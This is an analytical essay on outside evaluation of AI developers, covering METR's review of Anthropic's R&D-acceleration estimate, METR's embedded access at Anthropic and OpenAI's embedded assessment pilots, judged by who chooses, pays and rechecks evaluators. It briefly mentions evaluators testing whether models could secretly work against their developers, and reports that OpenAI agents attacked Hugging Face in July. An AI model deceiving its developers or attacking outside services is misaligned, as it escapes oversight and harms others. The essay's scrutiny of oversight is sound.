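METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

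This disagreement seems to be about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

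The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. By leaving out its doubts, Anthropic made the question look more settled than its own staff believed. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they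 would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, the redactions were small and METR considered them justified on balance.

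METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it could not discuss, which is much better than silent redaction. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepted that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that outsiders should not also have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement. If evaluators publish their evidence, others can tell which evaluators are rigorous and which go easy on a company.

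### METR's desk at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with six people from METR. They have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

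Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a clear improvement on some of METR's older agreements with companies, which, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, required it to submit certain reports for approval.

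Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

The bank comparison is too flattering in one respect, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and no law requires it to keep METR there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. An accountant with strong social ties to a client might have to decline the audit, and Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

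These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its record doesn't look like that of a captive auditor. METR said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, that a report did not support its conclusion and that Anthropic had hidden most of the best evidence. METR has not yet made a finding that could stop Anthropic from releasing an important model, which would be the hardest test of its independence.

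### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Since 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy has allowed the Trust, the body that oversees the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers but needs the Trust's approval for them. It must also brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but Anthropic still selects the candidates. The Trust's power to request a review would matter most if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not used this power for the August report. METR's reviews of that report went ahead anyway.

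### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman answered Amodei's promise on 12 September with a pledge that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
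| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and later the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Under these terms, starting in early December, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

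Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could matter a lot, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete findings.

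Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will publish two reports and may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

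Under another rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule keeps office rumours out of the report, but it could also exclude an employee's true and damaging account.

OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. It can end the Apollo and Transluce pilots simply by letting them expire, although OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

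Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire also plans to publish some findings, though. Mowshowitz cites a report that it turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

These agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. OpenAI thus scored itself on the easier of two pledges it had made on the same subject, though it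 could still keep Altman's pledge by widening access next year.

### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose or paid them and someone else repeated some of their measurements. The new AI arrangements only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
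| Who chooses | Random assignment | Anthropic, with the Trust approving outside reviewers of Risk Reports | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR took no fee for its eleven-week assessment | Transluce takes no fee |
| Who rechecks | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings | No routine recheck announced | No routine recheck announced |

Outside evaluators are most independent of the companies in their funding. METR can afford to refuse fees, since its *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. But evaluators still depend on the companies for access, which donors can't supply. METR acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models, which it uses for its research as well as its evaluations.

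The lack of rechecks is the most serious weakness. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Apollo and METR will both study how OpenAI's models behave in training, so they may catch some of each other's mistakes. In a proper recheck, a second team would see the same evidence, including the redacted parts, without being told the first team's conclusions. Anthropic could arrange this for METR's November estimate without publishing any secrets.

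### Current risk and past promises

None of these agreements specifically assigns an evaluator to grade a company's past forecasts or review its old pledges one by one. OpenAI's four evaluators are studying its models, tests and safeguards. METR's published reviews of Anthropic mainly cover current risk, although they also check factual claims the company has made about itself.

Amodei's September promise comes closest to covering pledges, because it says evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". METR's team could start with Anthropic's roadmap goals. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic "broadly achieved" its secure research environment, but someone with employee-like access could compare the prototype with the original description, probably in a few days.

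Cotra doubts that verification should come first, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence. This argument is strong when a company makes a claim such as "the risk is low", but weaker when it sets a goal with a deadline and a list of tasks.

Common standards might lead to more precise claims. An industry standards body has been under discussion since September 2026 but remains a proposal. Cotra expects the industry will probably need shared standards enforced on every company, but thinks it lacks the groundwork, including a common understanding of how large the risk is and which precautions work. Evaluators already have a narrower standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which covers the conditions under which they work. Transluce will use it to document what OpenAI did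 and did not allow.
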